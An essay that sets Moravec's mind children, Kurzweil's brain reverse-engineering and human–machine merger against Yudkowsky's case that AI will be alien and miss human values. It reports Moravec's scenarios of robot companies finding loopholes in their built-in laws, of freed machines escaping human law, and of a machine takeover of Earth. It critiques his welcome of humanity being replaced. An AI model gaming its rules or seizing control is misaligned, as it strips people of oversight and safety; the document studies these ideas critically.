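# Mind children, brain reverse-engineering and human–machine merger as answers to alien AI

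## The argument that AI will be alien, and three replies to it

"Mind children" is the roboticist Hans Moravec's name for intelligent machines, which he saw as humanity's cultural rather than genetic offspring. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected such machines to carry much of humanity with them. Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), above all the American theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, did not expect this by default. They worried about *alien AI*, a machine mind whose goals and ways of thinking do not come from human beings.

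Moravec was writing in the 1970s, some thirty years before Yudkowsky put the case for alien AI in its best-known form, so he had no such opponent in mind. His ideas and Kurzweil's still work as replies. They describe ways for human content to get into a machine, and the case for alien AI depends on human content not getting in unless somebody puts it there on purpose. That case runs in three steps:

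1. Possible minds are enormously many, and human minds are a tiny cluster among them.
2. Human values are a small and detailed target within that space.
3. Nothing about building an intelligent machine leads the builder to the target by accident.

If all three hold, a powerful AI will probably lack human values unless its makers try to give it those values and succeed. Muehlhauser and Helm warn that a self-improving AI might grow so powerful that people could not stop it from achieving its goals, and that the result could be disastrous if those goals differ from ours.

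### A dot on a very large map

The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about the structure of the space of possible minds in 1984. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2014) starts his own survey, *The Universe of Minds*, from Sloman's paper. He treats every mind as software and deduces that there are infinitely many.

The version that most later writers have in view comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. He asks the reader to picture a map. All human beings sit in one small dot. Around the dot lies an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be far cleverer than any living person but which we would still recognise as people. A wider region holds the posthuman minds, meaning everything that a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the sphere is minds in general, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. (The sphere itself floats in a larger space of "optimization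 processes", where natural selection has its place: it produces intricate machinery without being a mind.)

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of his 2008 chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, gives a genetic reason why all of humanity should fit into a dot even though people seem so different from one another. Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently. Then only one individual in 1,024, or (1/2)^10 of the population, has the whole adaptation. Natural selection can hardly favour a gene whose benefit depends on nine others that are usually missing. So in a species that reproduces sexually, practically every member has the same complicated machinery, and only the details vary. One robin has smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. On this account, human brains share an architecture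 and a set of basic emotions for the same reason.

AI designs have no common gene pool to keep them similar. Yudkowsky writes that two of them might be "less similar to each other than you are to a petunia". "What will AIs do?" is therefore a badly formed question, since "AIs" covers nearly all possible minds other than human ones.

He backs this with a count of the minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. There are roughly two to the power of a trillion of them, a number some 300 billion digits long. Any claim that *all* such minds do something has that many chances to be false. Even if only one mind in a billion billion is an exception, the number of exceptions is just 18 digits shorter than the total. A claim that *at least one* mind does something has equally many chances to be true. *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI, makes the same calculation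 with a billion yes-or-no design choices and adds a more hopeful corollary. If most minds have some property that we dislike, the space is wide enough that we may be able to find an unusual design without it.

One reader of the 2008 post complained that Yudkowsky counts a human brain as a mind and excludes evolution, but never defines a mind or makes clear whether AIXI (a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power) is one. Phil Goetz agreed that the space is very large but disputed one of the supporting examples. Yudkowsky had cited ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is nearly identical in animals, plants and bacteria, as something that people and petunias have in common. Goetz answered that every English document contains the word "the", and that this hardly makes *Hamlet* closer to a restaurant menu than an English novel is to a Russian one. His objection is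 fair, because a common part tells us little about how alike two wholes are, and the map has no scale for measuring the distance between a person and a given AI. But the first step of the argument depends only on the size of the space, which Goetz's objection doesn't challenge.

### The small target

A large space of possible minds is no threat if most of those minds are benign. A few months later, Yudkowsky (2009) addressed this point in *Value is Fragile*, claiming that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". By metamorals he means, roughly, the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals.

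Yudkowsky supports this by imagining minds that each lack one human value. The first lacks only boredom, the wish not to do the same thing again and again, so it finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. The second wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind them, so it feels forever as if it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third lacks only the value of subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He thinks that not every omission would be this bad, but that more than one would be.

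These thought experiments rest on the reader agreeing that each outcome is worthless. They also assume a mind powerful enough to impose its one defect on everything, which is a claim about power as much as about value. Still, they give reason to doubt that "mostly human" values are nearly as good as human ones.

The target's complexity is separate from its fragility. Arbital's *Complexity of value* takes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake and argues that no one could write it out as a page of Python code. Many items have no obvious short definition that would distinguish the valuable form from a worthless imitation. The entry concedes that nobody can prove this without first settling what kind of thing values are.

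Yudkowsky describes the good outcome as a galaxy of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits, people whose life stories he could never follow. The future he wants therefore doesn't have to look human. But he thinks even the taste for such variety is a human value, and that a machine without it would produce something dull. His standard example is a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips.

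### Why a builder would miss

The third step is the contested one, because engineers do not choose designs at random. Even if the space of possible minds is large and the human-like part of it is small, engineers will miss that part only if they aim poorly.

Yudkowsky expects poor aim partly because a mind can be intelligent without having human values. He argues that most goal-pursuing machines would lack even human boredom, and would explore their options only as far as this helped them reach their goals, then keep repeating the best one they had found. The human craving for novelty for its own sake is one particular mechanism that evolution happened to produce.

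A machine would not adopt our values by thinking harder, either. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky recalls the pulp-magazine covers on which a giant insect from space carries off a woman in a torn dress. The illustrator might argue that advanced aliens would re-engineer themselves to prefer soft skin to hard shells, but an insect that likes shells has no motive to make that change. Similarly, an AI that can rewrite its own goals has no reason to make them more like ours unless something in it already favours that change.

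The builders themselves could create a working AI by accumulating algorithms that happen to perform well, without deeply understanding the whole, and believe with little reason that it will be friendly. Yudkowsky thinks the false belief is more dangerous than the ignorance, and he cites an experiment to show how easily such a belief forms. The psychologists Barrett and Keil (1996) found people who firmly professed that God can be in many places at once, then had them retell stories about God. In their retellings, God was in one place at a time and did one thing after another. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer, "Uncomp", with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. They also made the computer human-like, though less so than the first group had made God.

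This argument shows that AI won't have human values unless they come from somewhere, but it doesn't rule out a source for them. The designs that people will build, copy or train come from a small part of the space of possible minds, and the proportion of alien minds in the whole space tells us little about the minds in that part. The three replies build on this point.

### Descent, copying and merger

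Moravec and Kurzweil can grant that the space of possible minds is vast and that human values are a detailed target. They propose three ways for machines to get those values from humans without anyone having to write them down. Readers often conflate the three.

The reply from *descent* is that the machines are our children. They inherit our culture, including our knowledge, language, science, and whatever attitudes come with these. Their brains don't have to resemble ours. In Moravec's version, the universe goes to "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes".

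*Copying* means that engineers base the machines on the brain. They copy either its general principles or the full detail of one person's brain, in the hope that human ways of thinking and feeling will carry over.

With *merger*, the machines become part of us. The human being is there from the start, with memories and wishes intact, and the AI adds capacity, so nothing human has to be transferred to the machine. Kurzweil's claim that AI will be us is of this kind.

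The confusion goes back to the closing section of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978). In a few pages, Moravec describes machine progeny inheriting the universe, then a surgeon moving a living patient's mind into a computer, and then the minds inside the computers trading memories and skills until individuality gives way to a "community mind". Yet the ideas are independent. A machine could learn everything in our libraries and have nothing brain-like in it. A machine with a brain-like design might not continue any person's mind and might know nothing of our culture. And people could merge with some AIs while other AIs ran on their own.

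Yudkowsky's map helps distinguish the three replies. A merged mind and an exact copy of a person both start inside the human dot and move outward through the transhuman ellipse. A machine that borrows only some of the brain's principles starts at an unknown distance from the dot, and a cultural heir might start anywhere.

### Terms

Copying and merger both need finer distinctions. For example, suppose a team wants the world to have more of the musical judgement of a violinist, Clara.

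The team might study the hearing and memory of many people, work out the principles, and program a machine to use them. This is *brain reverse-engineering*, and its product is *neuromorphic AI*, which borrows some of the brain's mechanisms without being a copy of any person. (The word "neuromorphic" often refers to a type of computer chip, but not here.) The machine may judge music superbly, but it was not taught by Clara's teachers and does not remember her first concert.

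Or the team might scan Clara's own brain and model it in enough detail that the model behaves as her brain would. The model is a *whole-brain emulation*, and Clara's mind running on it is an *upload*. The upload does remember the concert. Moravec's surgeon makes an upload step by step. The surgeon simulates a clump of about a hundred neurons, and the awake patient presses a button to switch between the clump and its simulation. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and goes on to the next.

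A third possibility is *augmentation*, which leaves Clara in her body and improves her abilities with drugs, genetic changes, implants or a link to a computer. It creates no second mind, but it becomes merger if the link grows so close that an AI's thinking becomes part of her own.

### The writers

Most of the people in this debate took something from the mathematician I. J. Good. He proposed in 1965 that machines clever enough to improve themselves would go on doing so and leave human intelligence far behind, which he called an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, note that later authors renamed it the Singularity. In order of the first work that matters here, the main figures are:

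- Hans Moravec, roboticist: the essay of 1978 (its first version dates from 1976) and the book *Mind Children* (1988).
- Vernor Vinge, mathematician and novelist: an essay of 1993 on the coming Singularity.
- Robin Hanson, economist: an essay of 1994 on a world in which uploads come first. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length how suddenly AI would advance.
- Bill Joy, computer scientist: a magazine essay of 2000 warning that the future might not need people.
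- Nick Bostrom, philosopher: a paper of 2003 on the ethics of advanced AI.
- Ray Kurzweil, inventor: *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist: the chapter he drafted in 2006, and the posts of 2008 and 2009.
- Anders Sandberg, neuroscientist: a technical roadmap to whole-brain emulation, with Bostrom (2008).
- Carl Shulman, researcher on AI risk: a paper with Joshua Fox (2010) on whether superintelligence implies benevolence.
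- David Chalmers, philosopher: a long analysis of the Singularity (2010).
- Anna Salamon, researcher on AI risk: a paper with Luke Muehlhauser on the intelligence explosion (2012).

### Three questions for each reply

It matters whether this route succeeds before other AI is developed, because a faithful copy of a human mind is little comfort if it is built ten years after an alien one.

*Value continuity* is the survival of what people care about through the change from human to machine minds. A transfer might preserve memory and skill but not kindness, and if Yudkowsky is right about near misses, losing even a small part of human values could have serious consequences.

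*Does it prevent a separate AI?* A *separate AI* is a powerful AI that is not part of any human or former human mind. One group of people might merge with their machines and keep their values, while another group builds a powerful AI that is not merged with anyone.

The questions are not equally important for all three replies. The argument from descent applies to any AI that people build, since any such AI is a product of their culture. It therefore doesn't matter which kind is built first, and the argument depends almost entirely on the question about values. The argument from copying works only if brains are copied before a quicker method produces an intelligent machine. Merger must also keep pace with those methods, and must then remain competitive with standalone AI for as long as anyone can build it.

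## Moravec's mind children: what robots would inherit

In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) says in one sentence that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values", so we can see them as "children of our minds". His essays from the previous decade describe in much more detail how this should happen, and they are less reassuring.

### From genes to machines

Moravec (1989) starts *After Life*, an article he adapted from *Mind Children*, with DNA. About a billion bits of genetic information control how a human body is built, and natural selection took at least three billion years to find them. Fairly late in that time, it produced nervous systems that can learn. Learning stores information in the connections between nerve cells, and it works faster than selection because an animal doesn't have to grow a new body for each lesson.

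Culture began when animals could pass on what they had learned, by example and eventually through language. Information-handling machines later sped up cultural change, until technical societies were rediscovering within years techniques that had taken evolution millions of years. But culture still depends on human brains, which come from genes. Moravec expects this dependence to end when machines can think as well as people do, because they will then maintain and improve the culture themselves and design their own successors.

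Moravec thinks people have something to gain from the change. In *Mind Children*, he complains that our genes usually outlive us in our children and relatives, while too much of what our minds have worked to acquire dies with us, and machines would inherit this lost part. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, took him to be asking for a new tree of life in which the split between plants and animals is no longer the main one.

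This history explains how knowledge could outlive the people who produced it, but the survival of values is harder to explain. A machine could keep up our physics, factories and libraries while caring about nothing that the people who wrote the books cared about. Human children pick up their parents' values, at least in part, but they are born with the emotional machinery that Yudkowsky says all humans share. Moravec's machines get the culture without the genes, so they need a substitute for that machinery. His candidate comes from how he expected robots to develop.

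### How much computing a brain needs

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argues that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers. To predict when machines would match people, he therefore needed to know how much computing a brain does. He based his estimate on the retina, the part of the human nervous system that scientists understood best, because computer-vision programs already did roughly the same job. The 1989 calculation goes like this:

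1. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve. Each one reports on a spot, line or movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second.
2. A program needs at least 100 instructions to work out one such report.
3. The retina's work is therefore worth 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, about the power of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer.
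4. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. As a compromise, multiply by 10,000.
5. The whole brain is then worth 10 trillion instructions a second.

The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. A desktop computer in 1989 was about a million times too weak, so at that rate desktop computers would catch up in forty years.

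The fourth step is the shaky one, because multiplying by the number of neurons alone gives 1 trillion, while volume alone gives 100 trillion. Moravec later settled on volume, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) puts the new figure at 100 trillion and expects a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2030. The tenfold increase hardly changed his predicted date, because computing costs had been falling faster than he had assumed.

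Moravec had some evidence that hardware was the bottleneck. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) reports that the computers AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990, because spending on each machine fell as fast as prices did. When the available power rose in the 1990s, programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove themselves across the country. He also cited the chess computer Deep Blue, which reached world-champion level with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He found it plausible that the champion Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. However, nobody had measured how much Kasparov could apply, so the agreement between the two figures proves little.

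The mathematician Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990, replied that scientists knew too little about what the parts of the brain do for such an extrapolation to carry much weight. He also distrusted the idea of "equivalence", because a general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider's nervous system does could also do vastly more.

Hardware that met the first estimate did not produce a human-like mind. By the early 2000s, Moravec notes, several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations a second, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. He adds that roboticists did not have access to them. Even with access, roboticists would still have needed the software for a human-like mind.

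### Four generations of robots

For the software, Moravec put his faith in robotics. Artificial neural networks seemed to him to be at their best in simple learning of the kind that slugs do. Programs that imitated conscious reasoning could diagnose diseases but had no common sense: given the symptoms of a broken car, such a program was likely to prescribe an antibiotic. A robot has to see and move in the real world, and its builders could add abilities in roughly the order in which animals had evolved them. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, gives a timetable:

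| Generation | Dates | Computing power | Comparable to | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Reptile | General-purpose perception, movement and handling of objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Mammal | Learning by conditioning |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Primate | Modelling the world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 MIPS | Human | Reasoning |

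A reptile-scale robot can clean a house or cook a particular meal with the right program, but most programs will leave it with "the personality of a washing machine". If the kitchen is too cramped for one step of the recipe, the owner has to rearrange the kitchen or find other software. A robot that learns by conditioning will probably find a way to work in the same kitchen after several false starts.

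With a model of the world, the robot can practise in simulation before it touches anything, and can learn a job by watching somebody do it. Reasoning lets it draw conclusions about things it cannot see. When someone mentions that the bath is running, it simulates the tub, foresees the overflow and goes to turn off the tap. It can also accept instructions as loose as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot".

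Moravec put reasoning last, though he thought it easier to automate than sight and movement. He observed that two chess computers at his university already played at grandmaster level, while no robot could see and pick up the pieces on a real board as well as an average person. He explained that our ancestors had been perfecting sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract thought for perhaps less than a hundred thousand, so human reasoning would be easier for machines to surpass. He expected the AI industry to perfect reasoning separately, so that robot builders could buy it ready-made by about 2030.

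That explanation has held up better than the timetable. By late 2026, programs hold conversations, write software and do advanced mathematics, while the robot a household is most likely to own is a vacuum cleaner. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4*, Moravec (1998) describes such a cleaner, with small cameras on all four sides and a 1,000 MIPS computer. He also expected that by 2010 a machine would switch from weeding lawns to tuning cars when its owner changed the program, but such a machine is still not an ordinary household product.

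Moravec expected to be wrong about dates. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he calls his time scale "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". In *Robots*, a later restatement, he predicts that robots will match the larger mammals in 2030, whereas his 1994 timetable expected mammal-scale machines from 2010.

His larger mistake concerned common sense. He thought that reasoning programs could work only with small amounts of tidy information that people had prepared for them. A robot's world model would supply the rest, after decades of work by a large industry. As it turned out, programs got most of what common sense they have when engineers trained neural networks on enormous quantities of text, and no robot had to handle a single teacup. (Moravec did allow that neural networks could solve the whole problem, given enough time.)

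The order in which machines gain abilities matters for their values as well as for the timeline. In Moravec's version, robots spend twenty years learning to please their owners, and some learn to model people's feelings, before any can reason like a person. The machines that now reason well did not go through these stages first.

### Where the values would come from

A robot's likes and dislikes come from what Moravec calls conditioning modules, small programs that make its recent actions more or less desirable to it. They are separate from the programs that carry out tasks. One module might penalise a collision and another might reward a job finished quickly. Engineers today would call this a form of reinforcement learning, in which a machine adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. In the 1989 version, an owner can say "bad!" to a robot that keeps vacuuming an occupied room, and after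 a few repetitions it waits until the room is empty.

The robot also learns to react to the warning signs that come before trouble, then to the signs before those. Moravec warns that if the signals don't weaken enough as the chain gets longer, trouble messages could grow into a crippling phobia and success messages into an addiction.

Moravec also suggests how a robot might become kind. Once it can model another being's state of mind, a module could signal trouble whenever the model shows distress, and the robot would learn to behave in ways that avoid the signal. This is the closest he comes to a mechanism for a specifically human value. But somebody still has to write the module, and the robot could learn to avoid the signal by not noticing distress instead of relieving it.

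In the 1994 essay, the important machines of about 2050 are whole companies that run without human staff. Very powerful reasoning and simulation modules plan each company's actions, while much simpler conditioning modules, or a set of axioms, determine its goals. Moravec would have the law dictate the contents of this simpler part. They would be an elaborate version of the "Laws of Robotics" that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, with human rights and anti-trust provisions and a weighting to settle conflicts between them. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue, and anti-trust clauses would make a company split up when it grew too large.

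Human voters would back these laws, and machines would have no vote. Moravec has few qualms about this because "a robot can be constructed to enjoy the role" of servant. People would live on a pension funded by taxes on the robot companies, which would have to please human customers to earn the tax money. The voters' main job would be to protect the pension.

Programmers and legislators decide what Moravec's machines should want, write it in and correct their mistakes, so the machines inherit very little in the way a child does, by absorbing values while growing up among people. Moravec thus agrees with the third step of the case for alien AI, that human values get into a machine because someone puts them there on purpose. He differs from Yudkowsky mainly in expecting this to go well. He admits that companies with no desire to cheat may still find "creative interpretations" of their laws.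 He answers that the laws will need a period of tuning, but that only works if the companies let people go on tuning them.

The journalist Charles Platt reports in *Superhumanism* (*Wired*, 1995) that he asked Moravec whether robot companies would hunt for loopholes, as present-day companies do. Moravec brought up the police clauses. Platt objected that these were a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people made it, and that crafting the machines and their laws would be "the most important thing humanity ever does". This is close to Yudkowsky's view, and it is surprising from someone who thinks the machines will share our values because they are our offspring.

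### The Exes

The laws hold only where there are people to enforce and update them. High taxes on large and dangerous plants on Earth push the companies' research divisions into space, home to a new class of beings that the 1994 essay calls "Exes". Some are ex-companies, divisions whose parent firm on Earth has failed. Others are ex-humans. People who want to turn themselves into machines without limit must give up their legal standing as human beings and leave Earth. In return, they get a severance payment and complete freedom.

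Ex-humans have no built-in laws, while ex-companies keep theirs but live far from humans and taxes and rarely meet a situation where the laws apply. Ex-companies also redesign themselves without voters directing the changes, so Moravec expects the laws to matter less and less.

Moravec gives two reasons why Exes should stay decent anyway. First, no mind can foresee all the effects of changing its own character, so a prudent one will keep principles that have worked. "Why choose to become a psychopath?" he asks of the ex-humans. Second, honesty benefits beings who live indefinitely and can remember their dealings with billions of others, because nobody will trade with a known cheat.

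An Ex might therefore divide its mind into a detailed design that changes often and a "constitution" of general principles that it rarely alters. Constitutions do sometimes change, by accident, after long study, or when one Ex borrows part of another's. Exes with effective constitutions become more common, and those with bad ones die out. In time the constitutions will be "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world".

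This undoes much of his original promise. In 1989 he wrote that culture would break free of its Darwinian roots. Five years later he wrote that Darwinian selection "will remain the final arbiter". Selection favours whatever helps an Ex survive and spread, which may or may not include human values. On Yudkowsky's view that a near miss can lose almost everything of worth, a moral code that drifts this way is unlikely to stay on target for long.

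Concern for its reputation gives an Ex a good reason to keep its promises to other Exes, which can trade with it or punish it, but people on Earth could do neither. Moravec thinks that an entity that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten, and that this may be the usual fate of humans who wait too long to leave. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (Moravec, 1995), a longer version of the essay, the Exes' expansion reaches Earth and the robots that guard the planet are helpless against it. He adds that people may carry on as simulations inside the minds that have absorbed them.

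Moravec never claimed that the resemblance would be close. In both 1989 and 1994 he says that the finished robots will resemble us in some ways and in others be "like nothing the world has seen before". *Mind Children* goes further and says that a world of self-improving machines would differ from the living world as much as the living world differs from the lifeless chemistry before it. Such machines would be very far from the human dot on Yudkowsky's map of possible minds.

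### Inheriting our values, or replacing us without them

Moravec predicts that the machines will keep our values, and he also thinks we should welcome them even if they don't. These claims are easy to confuse, but only the first answers the worry about alien AI. Someone who holds the second accepts that the worry may come true and would welcome the machines anyway.

In his interview with Moravec, Platt paraphrases the prediction as saying that future machines will develop from our first programs as a child grows from its parents' DNA, so they should retain many of our priorities and values. The comparison is a poor fit, since Moravec says the machines will not inherit our DNA. Moravec himself says that humanity won't last long once the machines in space want the Earth, though he expects the takeover to be "swift and painless". He thinks the machines will be interested in us, as we are in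 the origins of life, but that kind of interest doesn't imply any concern for our welfare.

When Platt calls this outcome our demise, Moravec rejects the description. He says the robots will be "a continuation of us", and no more our extinction than a new generation of children is the extinction of their parents. He asks whether anyone wants thousands more years of "the same old human soap opera", and promises far more interesting stories.

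Moravec welcomes the machines because he expects them to lead rich and varied lives. A machine that turned everything into paperclips would have no interesting stories, and he would presumably be as disappointed by it as anyone. His welcome therefore depends on the machines inheriting at least a taste for novelty and discovery, which Yudkowsky counts among the human values that an AI would probably lack.

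Moravec sometimes argues instead that the outcome is inevitable. He tells Platt that people like him are "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and that anyone who dislikes the direction will get used to it. If that were true, there would be little point in calling the design of the machines' laws the most important thing humanity will ever do.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany as a Jewish boy, objected above all to Moravec's welcome of such machines. Platt reports his complaint that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, a later conversation with the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen, Weizenbaum refuses to argue about whether the machines are possible and predicts that they would take many generations. He objects to the idea that a human being is just an information-processing machine. He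 argues that calling people "meat machines" destroys reverence for them and makes their disappearance seem bearable, much as calling Jews vermin made it easier for the Nazis to murder them.

Pörksen told Weizenbaum he didn't really see the point of the comparison, and it is obviously unfair to Moravec, who wanted nobody killed and planned a comfortable pension for the whole human race. Machines have also advanced much faster than Weizenbaum expected. But his main point doesn't depend on the timing or on what Moravec intended. Someone who thinks a person is essentially information will more easily believe that nothing has been lost when the information is passed on and the people are gone.

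In the *Wired* interview, Moravec responds to the charge that he would force this future on people by saying he is only offering a choice. He expects people to decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and later to one that seems to understand them and has their interests at heart "because that's how it's programmed". Each purchase would be voluntary, but nobody would get to choose whether machines should replace humanity, which is the choice Weizenbaum cared about.

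In his review, Penrose raises a different possibility, that the heirs would not be conscious. Moravec assumes that thinking is computation and that a computer running the right computation would be as aware as we are. One of the two alternatives Penrose describes is the philosopher John Searle's view that a computer could in principle simulate everything the brain does and still experience nothing. If Searle is right, Moravec's robots could still overtake us within the forty years he predicts, but we would have handed the planet to "insentient robots". They would be much like the mind without subjective experience that Yudkowsky later imagined.

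Penrose believes that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computation can reproduce. On this view, computers would never truly understand anything, and people would continue to provide society's guidance and motivation. This was more reassuring in 1990 than it is now, because programs that write software and do advanced mathematics can take over a great deal of human work, whether or not they understand it.

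Penrose's remarks on control have held up better. *Mind Children* cheerfully discusses computer viruses that mutate and evolve, and Penrose, in his review, finds Moravec's calm about losing control of such things alarming. He writes that natural selection among living creatures has had billions of years of practice, and that he can hardly conceive of trusting a similar process among machines. Four years later, Moravec left the machines' moral code to be decided ultimately by such a process.

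Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was far more sympathetic. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) argues that people will extend and eventually replace their brains part by part, becoming machines themselves. Minsky therefore sees little sense in talking about "us" and "them", and prefers Moravec's idea of mind children. Rejecting the distinction is reasonable for someone who has replaced their own brain, since the person and the machine are the same individual. That reasoning doesn't extend to a machine built from scratch, though Minsky calls both "mind children".

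Minsky also asks what our mind children should know, how many of them we should make, and "who should decide their attributes". Parents have never had to decide all of their children's attributes, because genes and upbringing determine most of them. Minsky gives no answer, and says that no popular ethical system has proved able to meet even the challenges we already face. He concludes that robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children". He too thinks the inheritance could fail, since he says it is our job to see that the long struggle of evolution does not end in "meaningless waste".

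## Kurzweil's plan to build AI by reverse-engineering the brain

Kurzweil proposed to start from a mind that already works, whereas Moravec hoped to reach a human-like mind by adding one animal ability after another to a robot. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, calls the human brain the best available example of an intelligent process. His plan has four stages. Engineers build computers powerful enough to do what a brain does. Neuroscientists scan the brain in finer and finer detail, and modellers turn the scans into working simulations of one region after another. Finally, engineers implement the principles from these models on hardware much faster than neurons.

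Kurzweil admits that AI researchers had mostly worked without copying the brain. Chess computers search through huge trees of possible moves, while human players recognise patterns. Aeroplanes, similarly, don't copy the workings of birds. He says this was because nobody had tools precise enough to show how people think, and he expected engineers to imitate nature more closely as the tools improved.

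### Enough computing power

To estimate how much computing a brain does, Kurzweil uses three parts of the nervous system that researchers had already imitated in software:

- Moravec's figures for the retina imply about 10^14 (100 trillion) calculations a second for the whole brain.
- Lloyd Watts, a neuroscientist who models hearing, needs 10^11 calculations a second to locate sounds as well as a person does. The regions that do this hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons. Multiplying by 1,000 again gives about 10^14.
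- A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that coordinates movement, needs 10^8 calculations a second, or 10,000 per neuron. For an estimated 10^11 neurons, that comes to 10^15.

To be safe, he plans for 10^16. He thinks the agreement between the estimates supports them, but they are less independent than they look, because all three start from a region that handles sensation or movement and scale up by weight or number of neurons. If planning or language takes much more computing per neuron than hearing does, all three estimates are too low.

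These figures are for "functional simulation", which reproduces what a region does without modelling each of its neurons. Kurzweil calculates that an upload may need far more, about 10^19 calculations a second. A brain has 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or about 10^14 connections in total. Each connection takes about five milliseconds to reset, so together they can carry roughly 10^16 signals a second, and each signal takes about 1,000 calculations to model.

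The difference in memory is larger still. An expert knows roughly 100,000 "chunks" of their field, such as chess positions or the meanings of words. If this is 1 percent of everything a person knows, the total is 10 million chunks, or 10^13 bits at a million bits per chunk. Recording every connection in the brain would take 10^18 bits. So a machine that thinks like people in general would need about a hundred-thousandth of the memory needed to copy one person.

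Kurzweil's forecasts in 2005 were:

| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers reach 10^16 calculations a second | Early 2010s |
| $1,000 buys 10^13 bits of memory | About 2018 |
| $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations a second | About 2020 with special chips and idle internet capacity; otherwise 2025 |
| Sensors scan the brain from inside | 2020s |
| Software matches the hardware | About a decade after the $1,000 computer |
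| $1,000 buys the power of a thousand brains | 2030 |

Supercomputers kept to Kurzweil's schedule, with Japan's K computer reaching 10^16 calculations a second in 2011, but cheap computers fell behind it. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. He had estimated that a personal computer in 2005 performed more than 10^9 calculations a second, so his own figures suggest that one at the same price now performs more than 10^13, well short of 10^16. He still writes that the world has kept to his schedule.

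Kurzweil had allowed for mistakes of this size. In 2005 he calculated that if his estimate of the brain's computing power was a thousand times too low, the delay would be only about eight years, because computing would keep getting cheaper at an accelerating rate. The same reasoning implies a similar delay if a machine is a thousand times too slow. He also never claimed that hardware would be enough, and he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

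### Seeing the brain at work

Kurzweil compares brain scanning to spying on a rival's computer. Magnetic sensors around the case would show that one circuit board and the disk are busy whenever the machine updates a database. You could guess that the disk stores long-term memory, but you would know very little about how the computer works. To copy a circuit board, engineers instead put probes on specific points and follow the signals.

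In 2005, neuroscientists who studied living people still observed the brain from outside the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood, could resolve details of one to three millimetres, too coarse to show a single neuron. Magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, could follow changes within a thousandth of a second but could not separate signals less than about a centimetre apart. Researchers could see far more detail with methods that destroyed the tissue, and one was scanning a mouse's nervous system this way at a resolution below 200 nanometres.

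Kurzweil reported that the resolution of scanners outside the skull, measured by volume, was doubling every year. A thousandfold gain in volume is only a tenfold gain in length. At that rate, scanners that could resolve one millimetre in 2005 would reach the size of a neuron's cell body, about a hundredth of a millimetre, around 2025, but wouldn't reach 200 nanometres until the early 2040s. To finish in the 2020s, he needed robots the size of blood cells to carry sensors through the brain's capillaries. No such robots exist in late 2026, and fMRI still can't show individual neurons.

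However, the plan doesn't require a full brain scan, as uploading a particular person would. Kurzweil points out that reverse-engineering a region takes only its basic wiring pattern and an understanding of its few types of neuron.

### One region at a time

Kurzweil is confident about the third stage because he observes that a complicated system is often easier to describe than its parts. A single insulin-producing cell in the pancreas is very complicated, but engineers were already testing implants that measure glucose and release insulin, as the pancreas does, without imitating individual cells. He expects the same to be true of brain regions.

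One of his main examples is Watts's model of hearing. It has five parallel pathways and reproduces the processing in each region, but not the individual neurons. It runs in real time and can pick out one speaker against background noise, which speech-recognition software hadn't been able to do.

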